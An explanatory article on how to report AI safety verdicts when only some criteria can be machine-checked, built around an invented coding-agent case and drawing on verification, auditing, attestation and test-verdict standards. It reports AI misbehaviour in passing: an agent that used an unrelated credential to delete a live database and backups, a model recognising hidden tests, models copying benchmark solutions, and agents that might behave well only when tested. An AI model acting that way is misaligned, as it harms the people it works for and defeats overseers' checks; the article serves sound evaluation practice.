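# Reporting safety verdicts when only some criteria can be machine-checked

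## What is being reported, and what do the terms mean?

A safety verdict is a stated conclusion about a whole system, such as "this software is safe enough for hospital use". Several conditions usually have to hold for the conclusion to be true, and a computer can check only some of them. A proof checker can confirm a theorem about a program, a test suite can run the program and compare its outputs with the expected ones, and a scanner can search it for known flaws. These tools usually can't determine whether the tests resemble real use or whether the people in charge would react to a failure. Whoever writes the verdict, whether an automated evaluator, an outside auditor or the developer, needs to describe both kinds of condition accurately.

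Such wording is often missing in AI. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, rules in several jurisdictions rely on verification methods that only partly exist. People use weaker methods instead, which are informative, but they routinely treat them as more conclusive than they are.

### The agent case

Consider an invented example, the agent case. A company wants an AI coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself, to work unattended in its repository, the store of its source code. The conclusion that this is safe depends on ten criteria. Six are machine-checked, and all six passed:

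1. A proof shows that the permission filter blocks writes outside the project folder.
2. The test suite passes.
3. A scan for leaked passwords comes back clean.
4. A scan of the software dependencies, the outside packages that the code uses, comes back clean.
5. In 300 sampled tasks, a script found no destructive command.
6. A check shows that the logs are unaltered.

Four are unchecked:

7. The 300 tasks resemble the real work.
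8. The agent behaves the same when it does not suspect a test.
9. The list of harms is complete.
10. Staff will act on alarms in time.

"All checks passed" is true here. It reports the results of six procedures, which anyone with the same inputs can rerun. It does not establish that "the agent is safe", because safety depends on all ten criteria. Suppose the agent recognises the 300 tasks as tests and deletes nothing while it works on them, but is careless in ordinary work. The script still finds no destructive command, the scans are still clean and the proof still holds. The agent then wipes the project folder itself, where the filter allows it to write. Running more scanners would not rule this out, because none of them would test criterion 8.

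Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, give a compact notation for this gap, which they take from earlier work by Zave and Jackson. Let R be what the people concerned require, S the written specification, W the assumptions about the environment, and P the program. A correct development needs two relations to hold:

- P ⊨ S: the program satisfies the specification.
- S ∧ W ⊨ R: the specification and the assumptions together imply the requirement.

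Tests and proofs about the program concern the first relation. In the agent case, criteria 7 and 8 also concern it, because 300 clean runs support a general claim about the agent only if they are typical of its behaviour. Criterion 9 belongs to the second relation, because a harm missing from the list is a part of R that S does not cover. Criterion 10 is an assumption in W.

All four can plausibly fail. OpenAI research provides evidence for criteria 7 and 8. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes most pre-release evaluations as too narrow in coverage, unrepresentative and recognisable as tests. To try to avoid these faults, the researchers took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate in real use. Most forecasts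 were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, however, a misbehaviour they call calculator hacking occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. They attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. A sample can therefore mislead even when its prompts come from real users, and the company in the agent case has not shown that its 300 tasks do.

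An incident from April 2026 bears on criteria 9 and 10. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the account of Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. A coding agent working in a test version of the firm's software ran into a credential problem. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database and its backups in a single call to the cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for staff to do much about an alarm. The provider says it has restored the data. A list of harms based on file writes would have left this one out, and a filter like that of criterion 1 would not have stopped it, since the agent wrote nothing to a local folder.

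### Criterion, check and verdict

A criterion is a condition that must hold for the safety conclusion to be true. A check is a fixed procedure that a program runs to determine whether a criterion holds, and that others can rerun. A criterion is machine-checked if a check has settled it and unchecked otherwise, even if a person has judged it. For example, if the company's chief engineer reads the 300 tasks and finds them typical, criterion 7 gains some support but remains unchecked.

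The verdict is the conclusion about the whole system, not the result of any one check. Auditors have long made this distinction. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018) defines an audit finding as the result of comparing evidence with the audit criteria, and an audit conclusion as the outcome auditors reach after considering the audit's objectives and all the findings. (The current edition, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), lists additions on remote auditing as its main changes.) For example, "The script found no destructive command in 300 tasks" is a finding, while "the agent is safe to run unattended" would be a conclusion.

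*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) shows how far a single result can fall short of a conclusion. It examines 456 recorded runs of AI agents on telecom customer-service tasks. The benchmark's own scoring failed 231 runs and passed 225. Three further methods, including a program that compared each run with the written policy, flagged 176 of the 225 passing runs. In one passing run, the agent read that a customer's contract had ended and restored the phone line anyway; the scoring checked only the outcome. A flag does not always mean a real fault, so 176 is not a count of failures. Huang also does not treat the absence of flags on the other 49 runs as evidence of compliance.

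The metrologists' joint committee, JCGM, distinguishes verification from validation. JCGM's *2.44 verification* defines verification as providing objective evidence that an item fulfils specified requirements. JCGM's *2.45 validation* defines validation as verification in which those requirements are also adequate for the intended use. The company has verified six of the ten criteria. Whether meeting those six is adequate for unattended work is a question of validation, which depends mostly on criteria 7 to 10.

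### Formal proof, audit and safety case

The check behind criterion 1 is a formal proof. In *Formal Proof*, Hales uses the term for a proof that supplies every logical step, without appeal to intuition, and traces each one back to the axioms. A substantial formal proof has so many steps that a computer has to check that none is missing. The result is very reliable, but it covers only the theorem proved, which here is about writes outside one folder. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends formal verification for controlling what an agent's processes may read and write, but adds that it cannot eliminate all risks.

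The ISO guidelines define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and determining how far the criteria are met. The evidence generally comes from samples because time and resources are limited. For the most capable AI systems, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A third party with deep access to non-public information should verify the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. An audit of the agent case would therefore cover the company's arrangements for responding to alarms as well as the code.

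A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It links each claim to its evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aerospace and car makers also use them, and several AI developers have written them into their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a system after it is built, whereas in the older industries work on the case begins with the design and ends when the system goes out of service.

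Definitions of a safety case differ in how strong a safety claim they require. The British defence standard quoted in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) requires a compelling case that the system "is safe". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the weaker "acceptably safe", and one of the AI definitions that Feakins and colleagues collect requires that the system be unlikely to cause significant harm. All of them tie the claim to a particular use or setting. "The agent is safe" is therefore short for "the agent is acceptably safe to work unattended in this repository", and moving it to another repository would require a new argument.

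### Two senses of "cannot be verified"

People call a claim unverifiable when no machine procedure exists to settle it, and also when the evidence exists but the reader is not allowed to see it.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a clear mathematical example of a missing procedure. In it, a program may run only if it will never perform a certain forbidden action, and a gatekeeper must decide this from the code alone. A violation has a finite certificate, the number of steps after which the program performs the action, and anyone can confirm it by running the program for that long. But safe programs cannot all have certificates that a machine could check. Suppose they did, and take a program that carries out some other computation and then, if that computation stops, performs the forbidden action. The program is safe exactly when the computation runs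 forever. A machine could run the computation while searching for a certificate that the program is safe, and eventually either the computation would stop or the search would find a certificate. The machine could therefore decide whether any given computation stops, which is the halting problem, and no machine can solve that. So any checkable set of rules that clears every safe program also clears some unsafe ones.

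*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a related result for a single fixed input. A certification method that never certifies an unsafe agent will fail to certify some safe agent. Both results concern methods meant to work for every program and do not rule out proofs about particular programs. The company has such a proof for its permission filter. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs built to cause it and is not typical.

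The unchecked criteria in the agent case have no checking procedure either, but the reasons are more ordinary. Huang proves that if two cases look the same to a checker but have different right answers, no checker limited to that view can be right about both. This applies to criterion 8, because two agents might leave identical records on the 300 tasks even though one of them is careful only when it suspects a test, and no analysis of those records could tell them apart. To check criterion 9, a program would have to compare the list of harms with harms that nobody has yet described. Criterion 10 is a prediction about people, and although the company can hold drills, a drill only gives evidence about what people do that day. Criterion 7 is the easiest of the four to check, because the company can measure how the sampled tasks differ from its past work in length, language or the files they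 touch, though someone must still judge which differences matter.

Withheld evidence is a separate problem. Brundage and colleagues note that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. They propose that auditors give full reports to a developer's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders receive a summary or a redacted version. Those outsiders may be unable to verify even a machine-checked criterion. If the 300 tasks contain private source code and the company will not release them, the script's result for criterion 5 is no less sound, and any engineer inside the company can reproduce it, but a customer has to take it on trust. Wider access would solve this problem but would not help with criterion 9, because even the company's own engineers know only what they have managed to think of.

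### Three ways to report

One way to word a partly checked verdict is to cap it, which means keeping it at or below a set level while a given criterion is unchecked. The company might grade its agents as "unsafe", "safe under supervision" or "safe unattended", and rule that no agent can rise above the middle grade while criterion 8 is unchecked. Even if an agent passed every other check, the company would then report it as "safe under supervision" and give the unchecked criterion 8 as the reason it was graded no higher.

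Another is to give a confidence interval, a range computed from a sample by a method whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. This suits criterion 5. For zero destructive commands in 300 tasks, a standard 95 percent interval for the share of tasks in which the script would find one runs from zero to about 1 percent. The report would state that range and the confidence level beside the verdict.

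The remaining way is to list the residual claims in the report, which are the statements that the verdict relies on but no check has established. Sion and April show this layout in a mock report on a change to an online service. The report lists the requirement that users can read only their own documents under "verified". It lists the requirement that retrying a payment never creates a second transaction under "violated", with the sequence of requests that broke it. It lists simultaneous retries across several copies of the service under "not verified", because the test environment did not model them. A report on the agent case would list criteria 1 to 6 under "verified", nothing under "violated", and criteria 7 to 10 under "not verified".

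## What does a passed machine check establish?

A report that lists criteria 1 to 6 of the agent case as "verified" uses one word for results of very different strength. The proof for criterion 1 covers every write the agent could attempt, while the script for criterion 5 covers 300 runs. Every pass also depends on conditions that the check does not examine, such as a working checker or an up-to-date list of known flaws, and these are also residual claims.

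### Proof checkers

In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a program called the kernel checks formal proofs. Lean also includes a lot of software that helps people find proofs. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that users don't have to trust that software, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof the software produces.

*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, separates three questions: whether the statement follows from the axioms, whether the kernel that checks the proof works correctly, and whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. If the kernel is sound, an accepted proof shows that the statement follows from the axioms, even if some definitions used along the way look trivial, but not that the statement means what people intended.

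The kernel itself can have bugs. Lean 4.32.1 fixed a soundness bug that an OpenAI model helped uncover, and Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more that OpenAI reported after adversarial testing by AI. According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), an OpenAI agent found two different ways to use one of those three bugs to prove "False", from which every other statement follows. The paper's remedies include rechecking the proof with an independent program and keeping the kernel small enough for people to check.

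Wrong formal statements far outnumber known kernel bugs. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them backed by a machine-checkable certificate that the statement is unprovable or empty. The versions overlap, so these counts don't give an error rate. Some faults come from Lean's conventions. For example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and a formula that is correct on paper can mean something different in Lean. In one problem the assumptions contradicted each other. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so the kernel would accept a proof that establishes nothing about the original problem.

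The same could happen to criterion 1. Suppose the theorem about the permission filter assumes that every file path inside the project folder leads to a file inside it. On a real system, a symbolic link inside the folder can point to a file elsewhere. The proof would still be valid, but the agent could write outside the folder through the link. The assumption about paths lies outside the verification boundary, which separates what a machine-checked proof covers from what people trust without one. Verified software has failed because of faults outside this boundary.

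### Static analysers

A static analyser examines source code without running it. A sound analyser accounts for every behaviour the program could have, usually by overestimating the possibilities. If it reports no division by zero, the program never divides by zero, provided the analyser models the programming language correctly. Overestimating can cause false alarms, and no analyser for general programs can avoid them entirely without missing some real errors, for the reason Pérez-Acle gives in the argument about checkable rules. An unsound analyser looks for suspicious patterns or follows only some paths through the code. It is often faster and easier to use, but it can miss errors, so a clean result doesn't establish that the program has none.

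Both scans in the agent case are unsound in this sense. The password scanner compares text with known formats and would miss a password in an unusual format. The dependency scanner compares package versions with a database of published flaws, so today's result does not include a flaw published next week.

For learned systems, static analysis covers only part of the problem. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance from around 2020 on self-driving cars, Khlaaf and Ryan describe running an analyser on the source code of YOLO, a program that recognises objects in images. It found memory leaks and possible divisions by zero, which are worth fixing. But what the network recognises depends on its training, which the source code does not determine. Researchers have also tried to prove properties of the network itself, such as that small changes to a given image will not change its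 classification. Such a proof covers only images close to that one, and nobody can list all the images a car will encounter.

### Test suites and scripted scoring

When a test suite passes, the program has given the expected results on the chosen inputs in the test environment. Any claim that it would do so on other inputs is an inference, which is stronger the better the tests cover the program's uses.

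Scripted scoring applies a similar procedure to recorded runs of an agent. The script for criterion 5 searches each record for destructive commands. If it looks only for deletion commands typed into a terminal, it will miss an agent that writes a short Python program to delete the files. It would also have missed the PocketOS deletion, which was a call to a cloud provider.

A script that scores outcomes can also pass copied work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped the coding test SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

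### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's outputs. Evaluators use one when no script can check what they want to know, such as whether a reply is misleading. Its grades have an error rate that depends heavily on the task.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 for two jobs. The first was to decide whether warnings from their static checkers pointed to real faults. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.92, and its recall, the share of real faults that it flagged, was 0.83. The second was to compare formal statements with the original problems and look for six types of error. Here it missed about one real error in eleven (recall 0.91), and about three of every four alarms were false (precision 0.24). The researchers had assembled the 92 problems for this job from cases with known labels, and precision would probably be even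 lower on a set where errors were rarer.

Suppose the company replaced its script with a model judge, and the judge flagged none of the 300 runs. If the judge's version, instructions and settings are fixed, others can repeat the grading, and the machine check establishes that the judge flagged no run, but not that no run was harmful. Evaluators can correct an estimated rate of harmful runs for the judge's errors, but only after measuring those errors on similar outputs.

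### Attestation

The checks so far give no evidence that the stated evaluation took place, or that it was run on the stated model. Attestation provides such evidence. One method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip whose memory the computer's owner can't read. The chip uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the software it has loaded.

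In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) load a model, the test code and the test data into an enclave. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of all three. Users can later confirm that their answers come from the model with that hash. The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave.

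Newer graphics chips have enclaves of their own. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used one to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Google did not see the prompts, and the evaluators did not see the model's weights. The guarantee holds if the chip maker and the cloud provider do not collude and the software inside the enclave has no security flaws. The researchers acknowledge that the evaluators could not inspect all the code, that outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the operating system, and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Google also supplied the model and the cloud, so the evaluators still had to place some trust in the company they were evaluating.

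Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust a chip. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues describe a system in which the provider proves that a model with a given hash produced a given output, without revealing the model's weights. Checking such a proof takes seconds, but producing one took about 46 minutes for a language model of only 250,000 parameters, and every token needs its own proof. *Beyond Training* (2026) puts the cost for the most capable models at orders of magnitude above what is commercially viable.

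Neither method improves the evaluation itself. South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". An attested run of the company's 300 tasks would confirm that the script found nothing in 300 runs of this model, but it would not change the status of criterion 7.

Without attestation, however, even the model's identity can be in doubt. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a safety claim about a hosted model consists of two assertions: that some configuration had the property, and that people who use the model under that name now reach the same configuration. They collected 69,600 observations of six OpenAI model names over two months, using a fingerprint that OpenAI supplies with its replies. None of the names, including those with a fixed date, was stable enough. If the company's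 agent uses a hosted model, the provider could change the model the day after the 300 runs and keep the same name.

### Criteria that resist checking

**Does the specification match what people meant?** A program can compare two formal statements, but the intention behind them is not a formal statement. People can therefore disagree about whether a specification is right even after a proof, as happened with *Erdős Problem 124*, a question in number theory. An AI system called Aristotle produced a machine-checked solution. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the solution exploited a statement weaker than the one Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection that the statement came from, says the statement had an unintended extra assumption but the proof did not use it. The kernel could accept the proof under either account, so only someone who reads the original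 problem can decide between them.

Machines can still expose wrong specifications. The maintainers of that collection add simple facts that ought to follow from each new definition, and have AI systems try to prove and disprove the statements. If an AI disproves an easy special case, a definition is probably wrong. The maintainers have fixed 291 wrong statements in the collection, which now holds 7,559 statements. But when the attempts find no error, the statement may still be wrong in a way nobody has thought to test.

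Searching for new harms can likewise show that the list of harms is incomplete, since one omission is enough, but no number of searches can show that it is complete.

**Do the tests resemble use?** Even if the 300 tasks match the company's past work, they may not match next year's, because the company may assign different tasks once it trusts the agent.

A program can confirm that an alarm reached an engineer's phone within five seconds, but not how the engineer will respond. The engineer might stop the agent, or might dismiss the alarm because the last twenty were false, depending on circumstances that the program does not control.

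**Does the model act differently under test?** OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a coding task whose tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's later history, decided to implement it, and added, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The model had recognised that it was being tested and was trying to pass. Its conduct on the task is therefore weak evidence of its conduct elsewhere, though this is no evidence that it would have behaved badly otherwise. Attestation would not help, since the same weights can behave differently inside and outside tests.

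### Measuring the gap

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice measured how far automated scores for coding work are from the judgment they stand in for.

For METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The automated score came from tests those developers had written, which the agent could not see. The agent passed them 38 percent of the time, with a margin of 19 points either way. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged that the projects could not merge any of them into their code without substantial further work.

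Only four of those 15 had passed the automated tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and in one the core function was wrong even though the tests passed. METR estimates very roughly that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one. Even if a third of all test-passing submissions were mergeable, a sample of four would contain none about one time in five. METR adds that both projects have unusually high standards and that it made little effort to improve the agent's performance.

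METR's March 2026 study is larger and uses better judges. It concerns SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with automated tests. Four active maintainers from three of its projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes), of which 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR treats this as the highest rate one could expect, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50 percent.

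After this adjustment, the maintainers' merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests, even allowing for their inconsistency. They rejected changes for reasons including poor style, breaking other code and failing to fix the issue, so the gap reflects both code quality and whether the code works.

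METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their changes after a review. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated tools. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, the newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR notes that later ones might do differently. The 24 points were measured with older models on one benchmark, so they can't be applied to the agent case. The 68 percent is perhaps as instructive, because criterion 10 depends on human judgment and the figure shows how much such judgment can vary.

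### When a failed check is wrong

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which is not in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

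OpenAI chose these tasks because a model often failed them, so the 59.4 percent rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 tasks, which puts the rate across all 500 at 16 percent or more. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change on only one of 27 issues. Both results can be true, because a test that can reject correct work may still reject mostly incorrect work.

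OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of that benchmark's 731 public tasks are also broken. Some tests are too strict, and others check so little that an incomplete solution passes. Human reviewers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in OpenAI's AI-assisted review. A benchmark score can therefore be too high on some tasks and too low on others, and the total does not show which.

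### What a pass licenses one to say

A passed check supports the statement that a particular procedure examined a particular object and produced a particular result. To say that the criterion itself is met, the report must also state the condition under which that result would show it. For the agent case, the statements and conditions might read as follows.

| Check | What the company can say | Condition for relying on it |
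|---|---|---|
| 1. Proof | In the formal model, the filter blocks every write outside the project folder. | The kernel is sound, and the model matches the real filter and file system. |
| 2. Test suite | The program gave the expected result in every test. | The expected results are right, and the tests cover the functions that matter. |
| 3. Password scan | No text in the scanned files matched the scanner's patterns. | The scan included every file, and the patterns cover the passwords in use. |
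| 4. Dependency scan | On the scan date, no listed package had a published flaw. | The package list is complete, and the company repeats the scan. |
| 5. Script | The script found no destructive command in 300 runs. | The script recognises the destructive commands that matter, and the agent in use is the one tested. |
| 6. Log check | The logs match the hashes recorded earlier. | The logs were complete when the hashes were made, and nobody has replaced the hashes. |

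A single genuine failure would make the verdict false. But the six passes support at most a conditional verdict that the agent is acceptably safe to work unattended in this repository if the conditions in the table and criteria 7 to 10 all hold.

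## What should an automated evaluator output for a criterion it cannot check?

The agent has passed six criteria, and the company's evaluation tool must also report something for the four it cannot check. Many tools summarise their results as a percentage, which depends heavily on the denominator. Here, the agent would score 100% if the tool divided by the six criteria it checked, but 60% if it divided by all ten.

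### The denominator

The tool can summarize the agent case in three ways, all of them true. It can print 100 percent, dividing the six criteria that hold by the six it checked. It can print 60 percent, dividing by the ten the verdict requires. Or it can print "between 60 and 100 percent", since the figure is 60 if all four unchecked criteria are false and 100 if they all hold.

The 100 percent figure is the most misleading, because a reader who sees it alone will assume that it covers everything safety requires. The score can also rise without any improvement in safety. If the dependency scan fails, the score drops to five out of six, or 83 percent. If the company then removes that scan from the tool, the score returns to 100 percent even though the flawed package is still installed.

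An agent that passed six checks and failed four would also score 60 percent, even though that agent is known to be unsafe and this one is not. Scoring this way also penalises the company for thinking carefully about safety. If it realises that the agent must meet an eleventh criterion that no program can check, the score drops to 55 percent although the agent has not changed.

The range avoids both faults. It covers every way the four unchecked criteria could turn out, and it is not a confidence interval because it involves no sampling. The verdict requires all ten criteria, so it would be false with nine met, just as it would with six, but some readers may still take the range to mean that the agent is about 80 percent safe. Plain counts, such as "6 passed, 0 failed, 4 not checked, 10 required", are harder to misread.

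*Understanding your report*, the documentation for a tool that tests digital identity credentials, describes a similar layout. Cards at the top of the report count the results of automatically tested controls only, and a separate line gives the number of controls in scope that the tool does not test yet. This works as long as nobody copies the cards without the line. However, the tool also displays a green banner stating that a credential satisfies all the controls required at higher tiers. The banner appears when no control fails at the higher tiers and those tiers add no outstanding controls beyond the current tier's. As the documentation words these conditions, an untested control that applies at every tier would violate neither, so the banner could appear without anyone having checked it.

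Eclipse S-CORE's *Platform Verification Report*, a template for automotive software, marks each test as passed, failed or not run, and has a separate verdict on how completely the tests cover the requirements. For the agent case, the test results would show no failures, and the coverage verdict would show that four criteria have no check.

### Test verdicts that can only get worse

Several standards define results beyond pass and fail, along with rules for combining them. TTCN-3 is a programming language used mainly to test telecommunications equipment. The European standards body ETSI (2021) defines five verdicts for it: none, pass, inconclusive, fail and error. In one of ETSI's examples, a test waits for a message, requests a repeat if the time runs out, and waits again. The verdict is pass if the right message arrives, fail if a wrong one does, and inconclusive if the time runs out again.

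Each component of a test starts with the verdict "none" and can change it as the test proceeds. An inconclusive result replaces a pass, and a fail replaces either, but a later pass cannot replace an inconclusive result or a fail. The test system sets "error" when the test breaks down, and no other verdict can replace it. The same rules combine the components' verdicts into one for the whole test.

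If the company's tool recorded criteria 7 to 10 as inconclusive, these rules would make the overall verdict inconclusive, however many other checks passed. But if the tool has a component for criterion 9 that never sets a verdict, that component's result is "none". Because "none" combined with "pass" gives "pass", the overall verdict is a pass when the other checks pass. The rules therefore alert a reader to an unchecked criterion only if somebody has recorded it as inconclusive.

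The reason for an inconclusive result can also get lost. A TTCN-3 test can store a short explanation with its verdict, but a later fail without an explanation replaces the verdict and erases the stored text. An evaluator that follows this model should keep a separate explanation for every criterion.

### Security checklists

XCCDF is a format for security checklists that Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) specified for NIST, the US standards institute. A typical rule might require passwords of a minimum length. Two of the nine possible results for a rule matter most here. "Notchecked" means the checking program did not evaluate the rule, for example because nobody has written a check for it. "Unknown" means the checking program ran into a problem, such as output it could not interpret.

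For a reader who wants to know whether the system is safe, "notchecked" and "unknown" are nearly equivalent, since neither establishes that the rule is met. But NIST treats them very differently. When a rule joins several checks with "and", a pass combined with "notchecked" gives a pass, while a pass combined with "unknown" gives "unknown". (The truth table contradicts the text above it, which requires every part to pass.) The default score leaves "notchecked" rules out of the denominator and keeps "unknown" ones in. The stricter absolute score is 1 if every applicable rule passes and 0 otherwise, but it also leaves out "notchecked" rules.

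The following results assume that the ten criteria have equal weight. The criteria count as parts of one rule in the first column and as ten separate rules in the scores.

| Result recorded for criteria 7 to 10 | All ten joined by "and" | Default score | Absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notchecked | Pass | 100 | 1 |
| Unknown | Unknown | 60 | 0 |

The choice between the two labels changes the same agent's score from perfect to 60, or from 1 to 0. "Notchecked" is the correct label under the definitions, but it produces the misleading score. Excluding unchecked rules makes sense for comparing computers on the rules a tool supports, but not for a safety verdict, which also depends on the unsupported rules.

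XCCDF also lets an auditor override a result after a manual inspection. The file records the old result, the new one, the reason, the time and the auditor's name. If the company's chief engineer read the 300 tasks and judged them typical, an override could change criterion 7 from "notchecked" to "pass". But a summary that only counts results would then show seven passes, without indicating that one was a person's opinion.

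### Results that need human judgment

The *Evaluation and Report Language (EARL) 1.0 Schema*, a vocabulary from the web standards body W3C, keeps this distinction visible by providing five outcomes: passed, failed, cannot tell (written "cantTell"), inapplicable and untested. "Cannot tell" usually means that an automated test needs human judgment to reach a decision, and "untested" means that nobody has carried out the test. Evaluators can also record who or what program was responsible for each result, and whether the test was automatic, manual or a mixture. The chief engineer's opinion on criterion 7 would appear as a manual pass under the engineer's name.

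In the agent case, "cannot tell" would suit criterion 7 if the tool had compared the sampled tasks with past work and found differences that someone must interpret. Criteria 8, 9 and 10 would be "untested". With separate labels, readers can see that someone should review the comparison for criterion 7 and that the other three criteria still need a method.

W3C's *Accessibility Conformance Testing (ACT) Rules Format 1.1* (2026) uses the same outcomes. When one check produces several, the result is whichever comes first in this order: failed, untested, cannot tell, passed, inapplicable. W3C uses this ranking to decide whether a tool's check agrees with a published rule, not to judge a whole website. Applied to the agent case, it would give "untested", since nothing failed and three criteria are untested. Unlike in XCCDF, a passed criterion cannot override an untested one.

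### Three-valued logic

Most of these schemes resemble a three-valued logic, usually credited to the mathematician Stephen Kleene, which adds "inconclusive" to true and false. Its table for "and" is:

| and | True | Inconclusive | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True** | True | Inconclusive | False |
| **Inconclusive** | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | False |
| **False** | False | False | False |

If the three values are ranked from false to inconclusive to true, "and" returns the lowest value among its parts. One false part makes the whole statement false, even if other parts are inconclusive. If no part is false, one inconclusive part makes the whole statement inconclusive. TTCN-3 combines pass, inconclusive and fail this way, and XCCDF does the same with pass, unknown and fail.

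In the agent case, six criteria are true (if the conditions behind the six passes hold) and four are inconclusive, so the verdict "the agent is acceptably safe" is inconclusive. If criterion 8 turned out to be false, the company would know the verdict was false without investigating criteria 7, 9 and 10. An agent with nine passes and one inconclusive criterion would also get the verdict "inconclusive", so the tool should print the counts and the inconclusive criteria beside the verdict.

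Runtime verification, in which a program called a monitor watches another program as it runs, also uses three values. In the version by Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart, the monitor checks the run so far against a stated property. It reports "true" if the property will hold however the run continues, "false" if it can no longer hold, and "inconclusive" if it could still either hold or fail.

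A single destructive command makes the property "the agent never runs a destructive command" permanently false. But the monitor cannot confirm the property while the agent can still act, because the next command could be destructive. It would still report "inconclusive" after years without a destructive command. By contrast, "the agent ran no destructive command in these 300 runs" has a definite answer once the runs are over.

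A monitor that checks two properties together can sometimes reach a verdict when the table gives only "inconclusive". Before anything has happened, "an alarm will sound at some point" and "no alarm will ever sound" are each inconclusive, so the table marks their combination inconclusive too. The monitor can report "false" at once because the two properties contradict each other. The table uses only the separate results, so it can miss such verdicts, but it never reports a pass for a combination that is still undecided.

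### The cost of a wrong answer

An evaluator that may answer "unknown" needs a reason not to give that answer every time and a reason not to guess. The scoring in the Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) provides both. In this annual contest, programs called verifiers try to determine whether other programs have a given property, such as never reading memory they should not. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that this year's contest included 61 verifiers for the language C and 36,402 tasks for them.

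A verifier can answer "true" (the program has the property), "false" or "unknown". The points have been the same since 2021:

| Answer | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True | +2 | −32 |
| False | +1 | −16 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a verifier estimates a probability *p* that the program has the property. The expected score for answering "true" is 2*p* − 32(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 16/17, or about 94.1 percent. If *p* is instead the probability that the program violates the property, the expected score for answering "false" is *p* − 16(1 − *p*), which is positive only above the same threshold. Answering "true" gains 0.3 points on average at 95 percent confidence and loses 1.4 at 90 percent.

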